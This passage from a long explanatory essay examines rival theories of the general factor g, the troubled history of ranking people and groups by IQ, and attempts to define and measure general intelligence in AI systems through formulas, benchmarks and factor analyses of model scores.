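Tredoux (2025), who defends g, argues in *A Gaggle of g's* that a process able to contribute to any test is already a piece of general ability, so Thomson merely cut g into small parts. He also objects that Thomson never explained how a mind would select these processes or coordinate them on a problem with many steps. He is right that the assumption that any process can contribute to any test matters. If verbal processes could serve only verbal tests, the formula would not hold for a verbal test and a spatial one. But Thomson's theory still differs in substance from a theory of g, because under it two people can have the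 same overall ability through entirely different processes, and there may be no single quantity in the brain to find or improve.

Jensen and the psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that the evidence counts against explaining the correlations between tests by overlap in the processes they use. If overlap were the cause, narrow tests should have low loadings on g, but some have high ones. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards seem closely related, yet they correlate only modestly. Brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, whereas a theory of shared processes predicts general impairment. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, doubt that all of these findings are robust. The evidence from brain damage is also a problem for g. Kovacs and Conway note that some injuries impair spatial ability and spare verbal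 ability, while others do the reverse, which is hard to explain if people use the same general ability for both.

Thomson thought intelligence test scores were useful but considered Spearman's explanation of them unproven. *An intelligent Scotland* (Deary, 2013) reports that his one-room research group in Edinburgh distributed more than a million tests in a single year.

### Abilities that help each other grow

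In Thomson's theory, tests correlate because they use some of the same processes. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues proposed that abilities could start out separate and become correlated as a child develops. They called this mutualism, after the term for species that benefit each other.

One objection is that abilities may correlate because they affect each other, as the parts of a lake do. If a survey found that lakes with better water also had more kinds of plants and animals, factor analysis would produce a general factor of lake quality, but an ecologist would not have to look for a single hidden cause. Similarly, better short-term memory may help a child develop better strategies for thinking, and those strategies may make short-term memory more efficient.

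The model has one equation for each ability:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing. The first term describes growth without help. The ability grows slowly at first, then quickly, and stops at a limit, Kᵢ, which depends on resources such as the relevant parts of the brain. The number aᵢ sets the speed. The second term adds the help from the other abilities: Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j supports ability i, and Σ means adding up over all the others. Growth stops when the two terms add up to zero, which happens when

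xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

So each ability ends up at its own limit plus a contribution from every ability that supports it.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drawing the limit on each ability independently, with an average of 3. When they set every M (the strength of the help one ability gives another) to zero, the final abilities were uncorrelated. When they set every M to 0.05, the correlations were close to 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. They got almost the same results from a version with no mutual help, in which the limits themselves correlated at 0.5, as a g theorist might expect.

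Solving the 16 equations with every M at 0.05 shows how this happens. To get the final level of an ability, add its own limit to 0.2 times the sum of all 16 limits, then divide the total by 1.05. Someone whose limits are all 3 ends up at 12 on everything. If only the limit for memory rises to 4, memory ends up at about 13.1 and every other ability at about 12.2, so an advantage in one ability raises all the others. One person may have high scores because of an exceptional limit for memory, another because of language, and a third because none of their limits is low. A factor analyst would give all three a high g, even though their scores have no common cause.

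The model can also produce a hierarchy of factors. When van der Maas and colleagues divided the abilities into four groups, with strong support within groups and weak support between them, they got four group factors with a general factor above them. The model still produced positive correlations on the whole when some abilities hindered others. But the size of the correlations depends heavily on the average strength of the support. With 16 abilities, lowering every M from 0.05 to 0.03 reduces the expected correlation from 0.51 to about 0.14, and raising it to 0.067 makes the abilities grow without limit. A model with more abilities would need weaker support to give the same result, and nobody knows how many abilities there are.

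If vocabulary and reasoning support each other, as mutualism proposes, people who are ahead in one should later gain more in the other. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development*, tested this in 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with better vocabularies improved more in abstract reasoning, and vice versa. A mutualism model fitted the changes better than a model based on g. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same pattern in 227 children aged six to eight, and showed by simulation that similar data could have favoured the other models. Neither study tested whether changing people's vocabulary changes their reasoning, so another influence, such as better teaching, might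 explain part of the result.

Gilles Gignac argued that if mutualism creates the correlations between abilities, they should start low and strengthen throughout childhood, whereas the general factor seems stable from about the age of three. Van der Maas and Kan replied that his main premise was mistaken. The dispute is hard to settle because tests for three-year-olds and ten-year-olds contain different tasks, and the correlations may change for that reason alone.

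### A bottleneck that many tests share

In their process overlap theory, Kovacs and Conway start from Thomson's overlapping processes but argue that some matter far more than others. Executive processes keep a goal in mind, update information and suppress distractions. Nearly every difficult test needs some of them, along with more specialised processes for words, shapes or numbers.

John Duncan and colleagues demonstrated a failure of executive control in a series of experiments. Participants watched two streams of letters and digits side by side and read aloud only the letters from one of them. Near the end of each trial, a plus or minus sign told them which side to watch next. Some people regularly ignored the sign, even though they could repeat the instruction at the end of the experiment. Almost everyone who scored below about 85 on a test of fluid intelligence did this, while people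 with above-average scores hardly ever did. When the experimenters pointed out the errors after each trial, these people performed normally. They had understood the rule but could not keep it active, a difficulty that would lower their scores on many kinds of test.

In process overlap theory, a person has to meet each type of demand separately. For a verbal problem, a simplified version of the formula is:

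chance of a correct answer = chance of meeting the executive demands × chance of meeting the verbal demands

In the full formula, each of these chances depends on the person's abilities and the problem's difficulty. A strength can make up for a weakness in the same domain, but not in another. Suppose someone meets the executive demands 30% of the time. Improving their chance of meeting the verbal demands from 60% to 90% raises their success rate only from 18% to 27%. For someone who meets the executive demands 95% of the time, the same improvement raises it from 57% to about 86%. Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck. In a group where they are weak, specific abilities make little difference to scores, so different tests rank people in similar ways and g looks large. Kovacs and Conway use this to explain why the positive manifold is stronger in some populations than in others.

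On this theory g is a formative construct, the result of the abilities that go into it. Kovacs and Conway (2019) conclude that an IQ score is an index of specific abilities and does not reflect a general one. Van der Maas, Kan and colleagues use thermometers to explain the contrast. Readings from several cheap thermometers correlate across different places because temperature causes all of them, and a factor analysis would recover the temperature. An economic index summarises many figures, but it doesn't cause any company to succeed.

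Linda Gottfredson, an American psychologist who defends g, replied in 2016 that process overlap theory amplifies g theory rather than opposing it. Her reply has some merit. Working memory tasks, which rely heavily on executive processes, can correlate with fluid intelligence at up to 0.80. If a few executive processes limit performance on almost everything, a defender could say that they are what Spearman was looking for. The remaining disagreement is about how many such processes there are and whether they vary independently. Kovacs and Conway think there are several, that they are partly independent, and that no single one is necessary for every test.

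*Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* prefers process overlap theory partly for reasons of equity. Equity may be a good reason to report separate abilities, especially to a teacher who wants to help a particular child, but it is not evidence about what causes the correlations.

### What factor analysis cannot decide

Factor analysis can show that test scores fit the pattern a general cause would produce, but it cannot rule out other causes of the same pattern. In some cases the rival models are mathematically equivalent. When all abilities support each other equally, mutualism predicts exactly the same correlations as a one-factor model with equal loadings, so testing more people would not distinguish between them. Other kinds of evidence might, including studies of development, brain injury and training.

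Another objection comes from the Flynn effect, the rise in average IQ scores during the twentieth century. Kovacs and Conway report gains of up to 15 points per generation on abstract reasoning tests, but only two or three points in half a century on vocabulary and mental arithmetic. If general ability had risen, both should have improved substantially. Defenders of g reply that the gains were in narrower abilities and left g unchanged. But abstract reasoning tests are among those with the highest loadings on g, so on this account a population can gain 15 points on one of the best measures of g without any increase in g.

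Defenders also point out that a single cause is the simplest explanation, and that g is useful for prediction whatever explains it. Both points are reasonable, but neither rules out the alternatives. Several mechanisms could operate together, as van der Maas, Kan and colleagues acknowledge. In practice, the explanation matters because it affects how far scores generalise. If g is a cause, training that raises it should improve performance on nearly everything. If it is an index, training may raise one component and leave the others unchanged, and a high total is a good guide to a new task only if that task makes similar demands.

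### The charge of circularity

Another objection is that psychologists have only ever checked intelligence tests against other intelligence tests. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, trace this objection to the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test. If a new test is valid because it agrees with the Stanford-Binet, and the Stanford-Binet is valid because it agrees with older tests, then at least one of these tests needs to be checked against something other than a test. The objection is also about meaning, since people use "intelligence" for many things, including good judgement in everyday life, and test makers may have kept only the part they could measure.

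The usual reply to the complaint about evidence is that the scores predict things other than test scores. They predict supervisors' ratings of job performance, which is better evidence than predicting school examinations, since those are tests too. Scores are also stable. According to *The Psychologist*, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, about half of the variance persists from age 11 to about age 80, which implies a correlation of roughly 0.7. Scores also predict survival. In 2001 Lawrence Whalley and Ian Deary reported on Aberdeen children from a 1932 survey of Scottish schoolchildren, of which Thomson was the statistical chairman. A score 15 points lower at age 11 went with about a 21% lower chance of being alive at 76.

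The scores' predictive power answers the claim that they measure nothing beyond themselves, but it doesn't show that they measure one thing, or that "intelligence" is the right name for it. Childhood poverty can both lower test scores and shorten lives, and an index can predict very well without causing anything. In *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* (2014), van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom accept Boring's phrase as literally true and argue that if g is an index variable, it has no causal role. The choice of tests then partly defines what the index means, so a tester needs to justify that choice by what the score is for.

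### Ranking people and groups

From early on, psychologists and officials used intelligence tests to rank whole groups of people and to decide who could enter a country or have children.

Henry Goddard, who brought Binet's scale to the United States, believed that intelligence was a single inherited trait. In 1913 his assistants tested immigrants at Ellis Island. In 1917 he reported that about four fifths of the Jewish, Hungarian, Italian and Russian immigrants in the study were "feeble-minded", meaning that they had a mental age below twelve. Each national group had between 22 and 50 people, who had just crossed an ocean and answered through interpreters. Goddard's staff had not chosen them at random, and he acknowledged that they did not represent immigrants in general. By 1928 he had withdrawn several of his main claims about the feeble-minded, including that most of them belonged in institutions.

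In *A Study of American Intelligence* (1923), the Princeton psychologist Carl Brigham analysed tests that the US Army had given to about 1.75 million men during the First World War, and concluded that northern Europeans were superior to other immigrants. But in his own data, foreign-born recruits scored higher the longer they had lived in the United States, as one would expect if the tests rewarded familiarity with English and American life. Brigham decided instead that earlier immigrants had been innately more intelligent.

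He retracted this in 1930, calling his own study "without foundation". He gave two reasons. The tests could not fairly compare people who had not had the same chance to learn English. New research also indicated that the parts of the army test measured different things, so he had been wrong to add them into a single score and compare nations on it. By then Congress had passed the Immigration Act of 1924, which sharply restricted immigration from southern and eastern Europe. Stephen Jay Gould thought the tests contributed a great deal to the act, but Mark Snyderman and Richard Herrnstein found few references to them in the congressional record.

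In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), the US Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution. Examiners had given her a mental age of nine and her mother a mental age below eight. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the 8–1 majority that "three generations of imbeciles are enough." The third generation was Buck's daughter, whom witnesses had judged when she was a few months old. The daughter later did ordinary work at school and once made the honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws.

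Jensen revived the argument about group averages in a 1969 article in the *Harvard Educational Review*. He estimated that genes accounted for about 80% of the variance in IQ and called it a reasonable hypothesis that they also contributed to the gap of about 15 points between the averages of white and Black Americans. The geneticist Richard Lewontin replied in 1970 that the estimate did not support the hypothesis. In his example, two handfuls of seed from the same mixed sack are sown in separate plots, one with rich soil and the other with poor soil. Conditions within each plot are uniform, so all the differences in height there are genetic, but the difference between the plots' averages comes entirely from the soil.

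In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Herrnstein and the political scientist Charles Murray argued that intelligence increasingly determined Americans' place in society. They also thought it highly likely that both genes and environment contributed to racial differences in IQ scores. An American Psychological Association task force reported in 1996 that the gap had no adequate explanation, and that the little direct evidence did not support a genetic one.

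None of this refutes g. One factor could explain the correlations between tests even if Goddard sampled immigrants unfairly and Jensen could not infer the cause of a gap between groups from differences within them. A valid measure can also be used to support a bad policy. But the record counts against relying on a single scale. Total scores are easy to rank, but a ranking doesn't show which tasks went into the total or who had the chance to learn them. Brigham had to abandon his conclusions when he examined the parts that made up the total.

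### The 1994 statement and "Sparks"

In December 1994, during the controversy over *The Bell Curve*, the *Wall Street Journal* published "Mainstream Science on Intelligence", a statement by Gottfredson that 52 researchers signed. It defined intelligence as a very general mental capability that involves reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, understanding complex ideas and learning from experience. Its 25 points also covered average IQs by group, including a figure of about 85 for Black Americans, though it said there was no definitive answer to why the averages differed. Gottfredson later reported inviting 131 researchers to sign. Of the 100 who replied in time, 48 declined. Only seven of these said the statement did not represent the mainstream, and the others did not know whether it did or had different reasons for declining.

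The definition reappeared in AI research in March 2023, in a paper by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" described tests of an early version of OpenAI's language model GPT-4 on problems in mathematics, programming, medicine, law and other subjects. The paper's first version took its definition of intelligence from the 1994 statement and presented it as the consensus of 52 psychologists. Critics objected that the statement had appeared in support of *The Bell Curve* and included claims about race. By the version of 13 April, Bubeck and colleagues had replaced the definition with one they called informal, centred on reasoning, planning and learning from experience.

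All three of those abilities were already in the 1994 definition, so the revision changed the paper's authority more than its content. The definition makes no claim about race, and its origin doesn't make it wrong. But "consensus" overstated support for a text that nearly half of those who replied had declined to sign. The definition also included no method for measuring or weighing the abilities it listed, so Bubeck and colleagues had to decide which tasks to use and how much a success in one area should count against a failure in another.

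### Values in the definition

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that such decisions are never purely technical. They describe intelligence as a thick concept, a philosopher's term for a concept that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. To call behaviour intelligent is partly to approve of it, so anyone who defines intelligence has to decide what deserves approval.

They apply this to definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of tasks. OpenAI's charter defines it as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", which gives less weight to other kinds of work. Some definitions leave out physical tasks, but Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee. In 2023 two AI researchers, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and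 Peter Norvig, wrote that language models had already achieved the most important parts of AGI, though they admitted the models were weak at arithmetic and at keeping to the facts. Someone who needed accurate accounts might have considered other parts more important.

One possible defence treats AGI, like psychometric g, only as shorthand for results on an agreed set of tasks. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues reply that people still have to agree on the tasks, and that a scale for tracking progress may not be the best one for assessing risk. They also note that researchers who look for g in AI scores face the same problem as those who look for it in people, which is that something other than a general ability might explain the results. They want the people whom AI systems affect to have a say in what the systems should be good at.

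Their case against tests of people is weaker in places. They cite evidence from 2001 for stereotype threat, the idea that awareness of a negative stereotype about one's group lowers one's score. Later results have been less favourable. A 2018 study of about 2,000 Dutch secondary-school pupils, whose researchers registered their methods in advance, found no such effect on girls' mathematics scores. Their main argument does not depend on stereotype threat and is sound within its limits. Values have to guide the choice of tasks, but whether a system can do the chosen tasks is a matter of fact.

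Defining intelligence as success in achieving goals doesn't avoid the problem. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that several well-known definitions in AI do this, and so treat intelligence as instrumental rationality. Under such a definition, a machine that turned the whole world into paperclips could be extremely intelligent. A tester who also asks whether a goal is worth pursuing has to decide whether AI systems should question the goals people give them. Anyone who evaluates instrumental rationality directly, without calling it intelligence, faces the same decision.

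## General intelligence as a target for AI

### Reward across all environments

The definition of intelligence as success in achieving goals has an exact mathematical form. Two AI researchers, Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), after collecting some 70 earlier definitions and looking for what they had in common. Their formula applies to any agent, meaning anything that acts on its surroundings and receives observations and rewards in return:

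Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Υ is the agent's intelligence, and π is the agent, defined as a rule for choosing each action based on what it has observed so far. μ is an environment, such as a maze or a board game. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. Σ sums over every environment that a computer could simulate.

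Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and therefore weights of 1/8 and 1/32. An agent with expected rewards of 0.8 in the simpler environment and 0.2 in the other scores 0.8/8 + 0.2/32, or about 0.106. An agent with expected rewards of 0.4 and 1.0 scores about 0.081. The first agent scores higher despite its lower average reward because it does better in the simpler environment. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations deserve more belief.

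Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every environment. K also depends on the programming language, and in 2015 Jan Leike and Hutter showed that a suitable choice of language can put even a foolish agent near the top of the scale. The formula is therefore more useful as a definition than as a test.

Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence is very close to instrumental rationality. V is an expected reward, and in decision theory a rational agent maximises the expected value of an outcome. One difference is that the goal comes from the environment rather than the agent. Another is that the expectation depends on how the environment actually behaves, not on what the agent believes about it, so an agent that reasons well from poor assumptions can get a low score. Even so, an evaluator who adopts this definition of intelligence has chosen something like rationality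 as the target.

### Learning from limited experience

Legg and Hutter's formula gives the same credit to an agent that learns quickly and to one whose designers built in the right behaviour. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, objected to this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). As Krakauer summarises his argument, benchmarks measure skill, and a developer with enough training data can make a system skilled even if it has no general capacity to reason.

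Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out several weights, his measure is an average over tasks of

generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

where generalisation difficulty reflects how far the test situations differ from those the system has practised. Imagine two programs that play chess equally well and started with the same knowledge. One needed a million practice games and the other a thousand. The second is more intelligent by this measure, though a chess rating would not separate them.

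Like Legg and Hutter, Chollet defined his terms using the lengths of programs, so nobody can compute this measure exactly either. He offered a practical substitute, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only very basic knowledge, such as counting and recognising objects, so differences in schooling should matter little.

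An ARC score is still a measure of skill, however. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, reported in *Claude Opus 5* that this Anthropic model had scored 97.5% on the original version. To judge from that score how efficiently the model learns, one would need to know what it had learned before the test, including how many similar puzzles its developers had trained it on. Developers rarely publish this. The foundation has since released harder versions, but scores on those also measure what a system can do, not how much training it needed.

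### A checklist of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) hierarchy of human abilities to decide what that includes. They list ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing, each worth up to 10 points out of 100.

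By this count GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, scored 57%. The scores for individual abilities are more informative than the total. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories. For a company that wants a system to learn its procedures over several months, that zero matters more than the overall score.

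The total depends on a decision to weight all ten abilities equally, which makes it an index, or formative construct. A score of 57% therefore doesn't mean that a system is 57% of the way to any goal. CHC theory also describes how scores vary between people, so determining whether the same abilities are distinct in AI systems requires data from AI systems.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, publishes an index that is not based on a theory of human abilities. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe the statistical model behind it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They developed it, with funding from Google DeepMind, because AI models from different years have seldom been tested on the same benchmarks. AI models soon reach the top of most benchmarks, and researchers then replace those benchmarks with harder ones.

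Their model has one equation:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the capability of the AI model and D is the difficulty of the benchmark, both on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply scores rise with capability. σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. When capability equals difficulty, the predicted score is 50%. With a slope of 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. With a slope of 3, a model one unit above should score 95%. Psychologists use similar equations to score tests in which people answer different questions.

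Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks, choosing the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best matched those scores. About four fifths of the 6,802 possible scores were missing, but the method still works if enough models share benchmarks. Two models with no benchmark in common can be compared through other models that share benchmarks with each of them.

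The data do not fix the zero point or the size of the unit. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does doubling them all and halving the slopes. For the public index, Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* lists GPT-4 at 125.8 and OpenAI's o1 at 142.3 on this scale. In September 2026 Epoch AI put OpenAI's newest model at 167 in *GPT-6 Astra*. Epoch AI refits the whole statistical model each time new results come in, so old values can shift slightly.

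The equation assumes that one number can represent everything a model can do. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is false, but they chose it to see how well the simplest approach would work. It works fairly well, accounting for an average of 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores, although the equation was fitted to those same scores. A system that is excellent in one narrow field can still get a low index.

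### Factor analyses of AI benchmarks

Epoch's equation produces one number per model whether or not a general ability exists. Factor analysis can at least show how much of the variation in scores a single number leaves out. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks from HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks. Most correlations between tasks were positive, with an average of 0.56, but three factors described the scores best. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next piece of a text) 31%, and reasoning 17%.

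Burnell and colleagues also found that instruction tuning, extra training in following requests, correlated with better reasoning (0.44) and worse language modelling (−0.50). If a single ability determined all the scores, the same training should not raise one and lower another. But the models also differed in other ways, so the training may not have been the cause.

The three factors are uncertain. The three-factor solution scored 0.70 on a common index of fit, where researchers usually want at least 0.95. A second analysis, using Bayesian methods that cope better with small samples, gave much the same factors, but it used the same 29 models. Two closely related OpenAI models scored 3.58 and 3.11 on reasoning and account for more than three quarters of the variance in the reasoning scores. No other model scored above 1.04. Without those two models, there might have been no separate reasoning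 factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2023) used a much larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. They took results for 3,862 models from the website Hugging Face and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. Scores on their 12 tests correlated at 0.73 on average, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance.

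Ilić and Gignac call the factor they found in the models' test scores "artificial general ability", though Krakauer gives the name as "Artificial General Achievement". They chose the broader word "ability" because they left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning expertise that the models acquired in training. They also avoided calling it general intelligence because none of the tests measured spatial ability.

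Before looking at the results, Ilić and Gignac had sorted the tests into four CHC abilities, with a general factor above them. That model failed, giving impossible negative values for some of the variances. The correlations suggest why. They had classed HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short description, as a test of fluid reasoning, along with a set of elementary mathematics problems. But it correlated at only 0.45 with those problems and at 0.95 with WinoGrande, which they had classed as a reading test. They finally accepted a model with a general factor and one narrower factor for knowledge and reading, after adjusting it several times to fit the same data. These results don't support the CHC-based definition of AGI, but they don't refute it either, since most of the tests were not designed to measure CHC abilities.

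More recent studies have also found a large first factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks and found that a single factor accounted for 75% of the variance. The paper treats this as a weakness of the benchmarks, many of which seem to measure the same thing.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a lower figure, with the first principal component accounting for about half of the variance. The second component is only borderline significant. Models that score high on it are good at tasks in which an AI agent operates a computer, and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch AI named it "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all Anthropic's Claude models, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

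Krakauer found the strongest general component in 19 models that each had scores on five benchmarks, where it explained 90% of the variance. He then divided models by release date and analysed four benchmarks within each period. The first component explained 92% of the variance in the eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% in the next seven, and 64% in the last four, which included the first models trained to reason at length before answering. He takes this decline as a sign that AI systems are becoming more specialised.

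Four models are too few to show that, because their scores can have at most three components. Even if the tests had nothing in common, the first component would account for at least a third of the variance, and usually a good deal more by chance. When Krakauer instead added models one at a time to a growing sample, the first component stayed above 90%. He calls the results provisional.

He also removed the general component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, averaging −0.24, which he reads as specialisation that the general factor had hidden. But removing the component forces the average close to this value. The component weighted the five benchmarks almost equally, so each model's five residual scores had to sum to nearly zero. When five equally variable quantities always sum to zero, their correlations average exactly −0.25. Individual correlations, such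 as the 0.59 between competition mathematics and graduate-level science, may still be informative, but they concern only the 10% of the variance that the general component did not explain.

### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. Nine of Ilić and Gignac's twelve tests came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, and similar tests produce a large general factor. Epoch AI included tasks on video and operating a computer, and found a smaller general factor. Burnell and colleagues could find a factor for language modelling only because their tasks measured it directly.

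The range of models matters as well. Imagine two tests and four models, two from 2023 and two from 2025:

| Model | Year | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 20 | 30 |
| B | 2023 | 30 | 20 |
| C | 2025 | 70 | 80 |
| D | 2025 | 80 | 70 |

Within each year, the model that scores higher on one test scores lower on the other, a perfect negative correlation. Across all four models, the correlation is +0.92 because scores on both tests rose between 2023 and 2025, which hides the trade-off.

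Krakauer tested how much this affects his results by removing the average trend over time from each benchmark. Release dates accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in scores. Without the trend, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so across-the-board improvement over time explains part of the general component but far from all of it. The period-by-period figures are biased in the opposite direction, because models released within a few months of each other differ less in overall ability, and this restricted range weakens correlations, as it did among the Columbia students.

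Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across a set of benchmarks in which every pair had at least five models in common. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Epoch AI notes that these correlations depend partly on how far apart in time the models are. Some benchmarks cover models from 2019 to 2025, and almost any two tests will rank models that far apart in the same order. Others cover only about a year, so their rankings are more likely to differ.

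Model size may be the main explanation for the general factor. Kearns argues that the factor found in these studies mostly reflects the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. When he built a statistical model in which size influences abilities and abilities influence scores, the dominant factor disappeared, and his estimates predicted results on new benchmarks better than a rival method based on principal components. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, however, the number of parameters correlated at only 0.54 with general ability, or about 29% shared variance, and the gains were steepest below about 10 billion parameters. Size is therefore part of the explanation, but so are the amount and quality of training data, which Ilić and Gignac could not examine. Developers also train their models on overlapping internet text, so models may succeed on the same questions because they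 were trained on the same pages.

The analyses also handle missing scores differently. Epoch AI filled each gap with an estimate based on the five most similar models, which probably strengthens the general component, since a filled-in score can't depart much from the usual pattern. Krakauer's full table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks was only 42% complete, and for his main result he kept only models with no gaps. That avoids guessing but excludes half of the models, and the rest may be unrepresentative because developers don't choose at random which scores to publish.

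So many things influence the result that we can learn little about AI systems from the difference between 50% and 90%. But in all of the studies, benchmark scores mostly rise together, at least among the models and tests examined.

### "Deep" and "contingent" generality

Epoch AI describes two situations that would produce much the same table of scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability determines how well models do on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" one, there are many separate abilities, and improving each takes separate work. Scores still rise together because customers want models that can do many things and developers work on all the abilities.

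AI has provided examples of both. AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played better than any person but could do nothing else. Early large language models learned only to predict the next word of ordinary web text, yet they outperformed specialised programs on many language tasks. This is still the best evidence for the deep reading, because nobody had trained them separately for each task.

Claudiness is evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on agents that write code, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a result. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared their equation's predictions with actual scores. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests geography using images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues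 call this weak evidence, and Epoch AI has since rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed. Developers also spend heavily on specialised training data for particular industries, which would make less sense if general improvement were enough. But they might do this even if the deep reading were correct, if practice in one industry also improved performance in others.

A better test would use an unfamiliar task that no developer had trained for, and check whether scores on it follow general capability. Outsiders can't see the training data, so it is hard for them to know which tasks are unfamiliar. Haznitrama and colleagues came close by adapting three tests that psychologists use to study particular mental functions. Across ten models, combined scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with average scores on standard benchmarks. On one part, puzzles with abstract shapes shown as images, the correlation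 was only 0.09. The combined result supports the deep reading, but the puzzle result supports the contingent one, and ten models are too few to decide between them.

As with g in people, the answer determines how well a high score predicts performance on new tasks. Epoch AI expects capabilities to keep improving broadly either way, as long as developers can pay for the training. If the contingent reading is right, developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

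### Tests made for people

Test makers choose intelligence test items that show differences between people, and the same items may measure something else in a machine. Repeating digits backwards is hard for people because they can hold so little in mind at once, but a language model can read the digits again in its input.

Haznitrama and colleagues show how large the mismatch can be. In one of their tests, participants search for tokens hidden in boxes and try not to reopen boxes that cannot contain one. Eleven people averaged 0.90 out of 1 when they had to remember their moves and 0.98 when they could see a record of them, so memory was their main difficulty. The AI models always had the full record, yet several scored close to zero in the harder version when the boxes appeared as images. Adding a text description that contained no new information raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99.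 Across all the tests, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did worse in roughly the same conditions as people did. For the other eight models, the difficulty of a condition was either unrelated to its difficulty for people or negatively related to it.

An "IQ" for a language model, which compares it with a human age group, has no clear meaning. But a test made for people can still be useful for machines if researchers validate it again on machines. For example, an addition test can measure how well two very different systems add, even if it doesn't show what method each one uses.

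Another difficulty is that machines can be prepared for tests in ways people can't. After IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, the psychologist Douglas Detterman pointed out that IBM had built it for that purpose. He proposed a new set of intelligence test items that a machine would have to answer without special preparation. Ilić and Gignac suggest that today's language models partly meet this condition, since developers know they should not train on benchmark questions. This is generous, because benchmark questions are often public and may end up in the training data anyway.

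### A population of models

Factor analysis describes how scores vary within a population. Psychologists can sample people from a country or an age group, and each person is clearly a separate case. AI models have no natural population, since companies design each one to improve on earlier ones, and anyone can turn an open model into dozens of slightly different versions. If a sample contains fifty versions of one model and two of another, the correlations will largely reflect the differences between those two models.

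For their strictest sample, Ilić and Gignac treated two models of the same size as duplicates if changing a few letters would turn one name into the other. This catches obvious copies, but two models with unrelated names may still be versions of the same original. Looser samples of 1,599 and 2,415 models gave very similar results, so the general factor does not depend on exactly how strictly they defined duplicates. It may still depend on the kind of model sampled. Half of those in the strictest sample had about 7 billion parameters or fewer, much smaller than the systems that most interest regulators.

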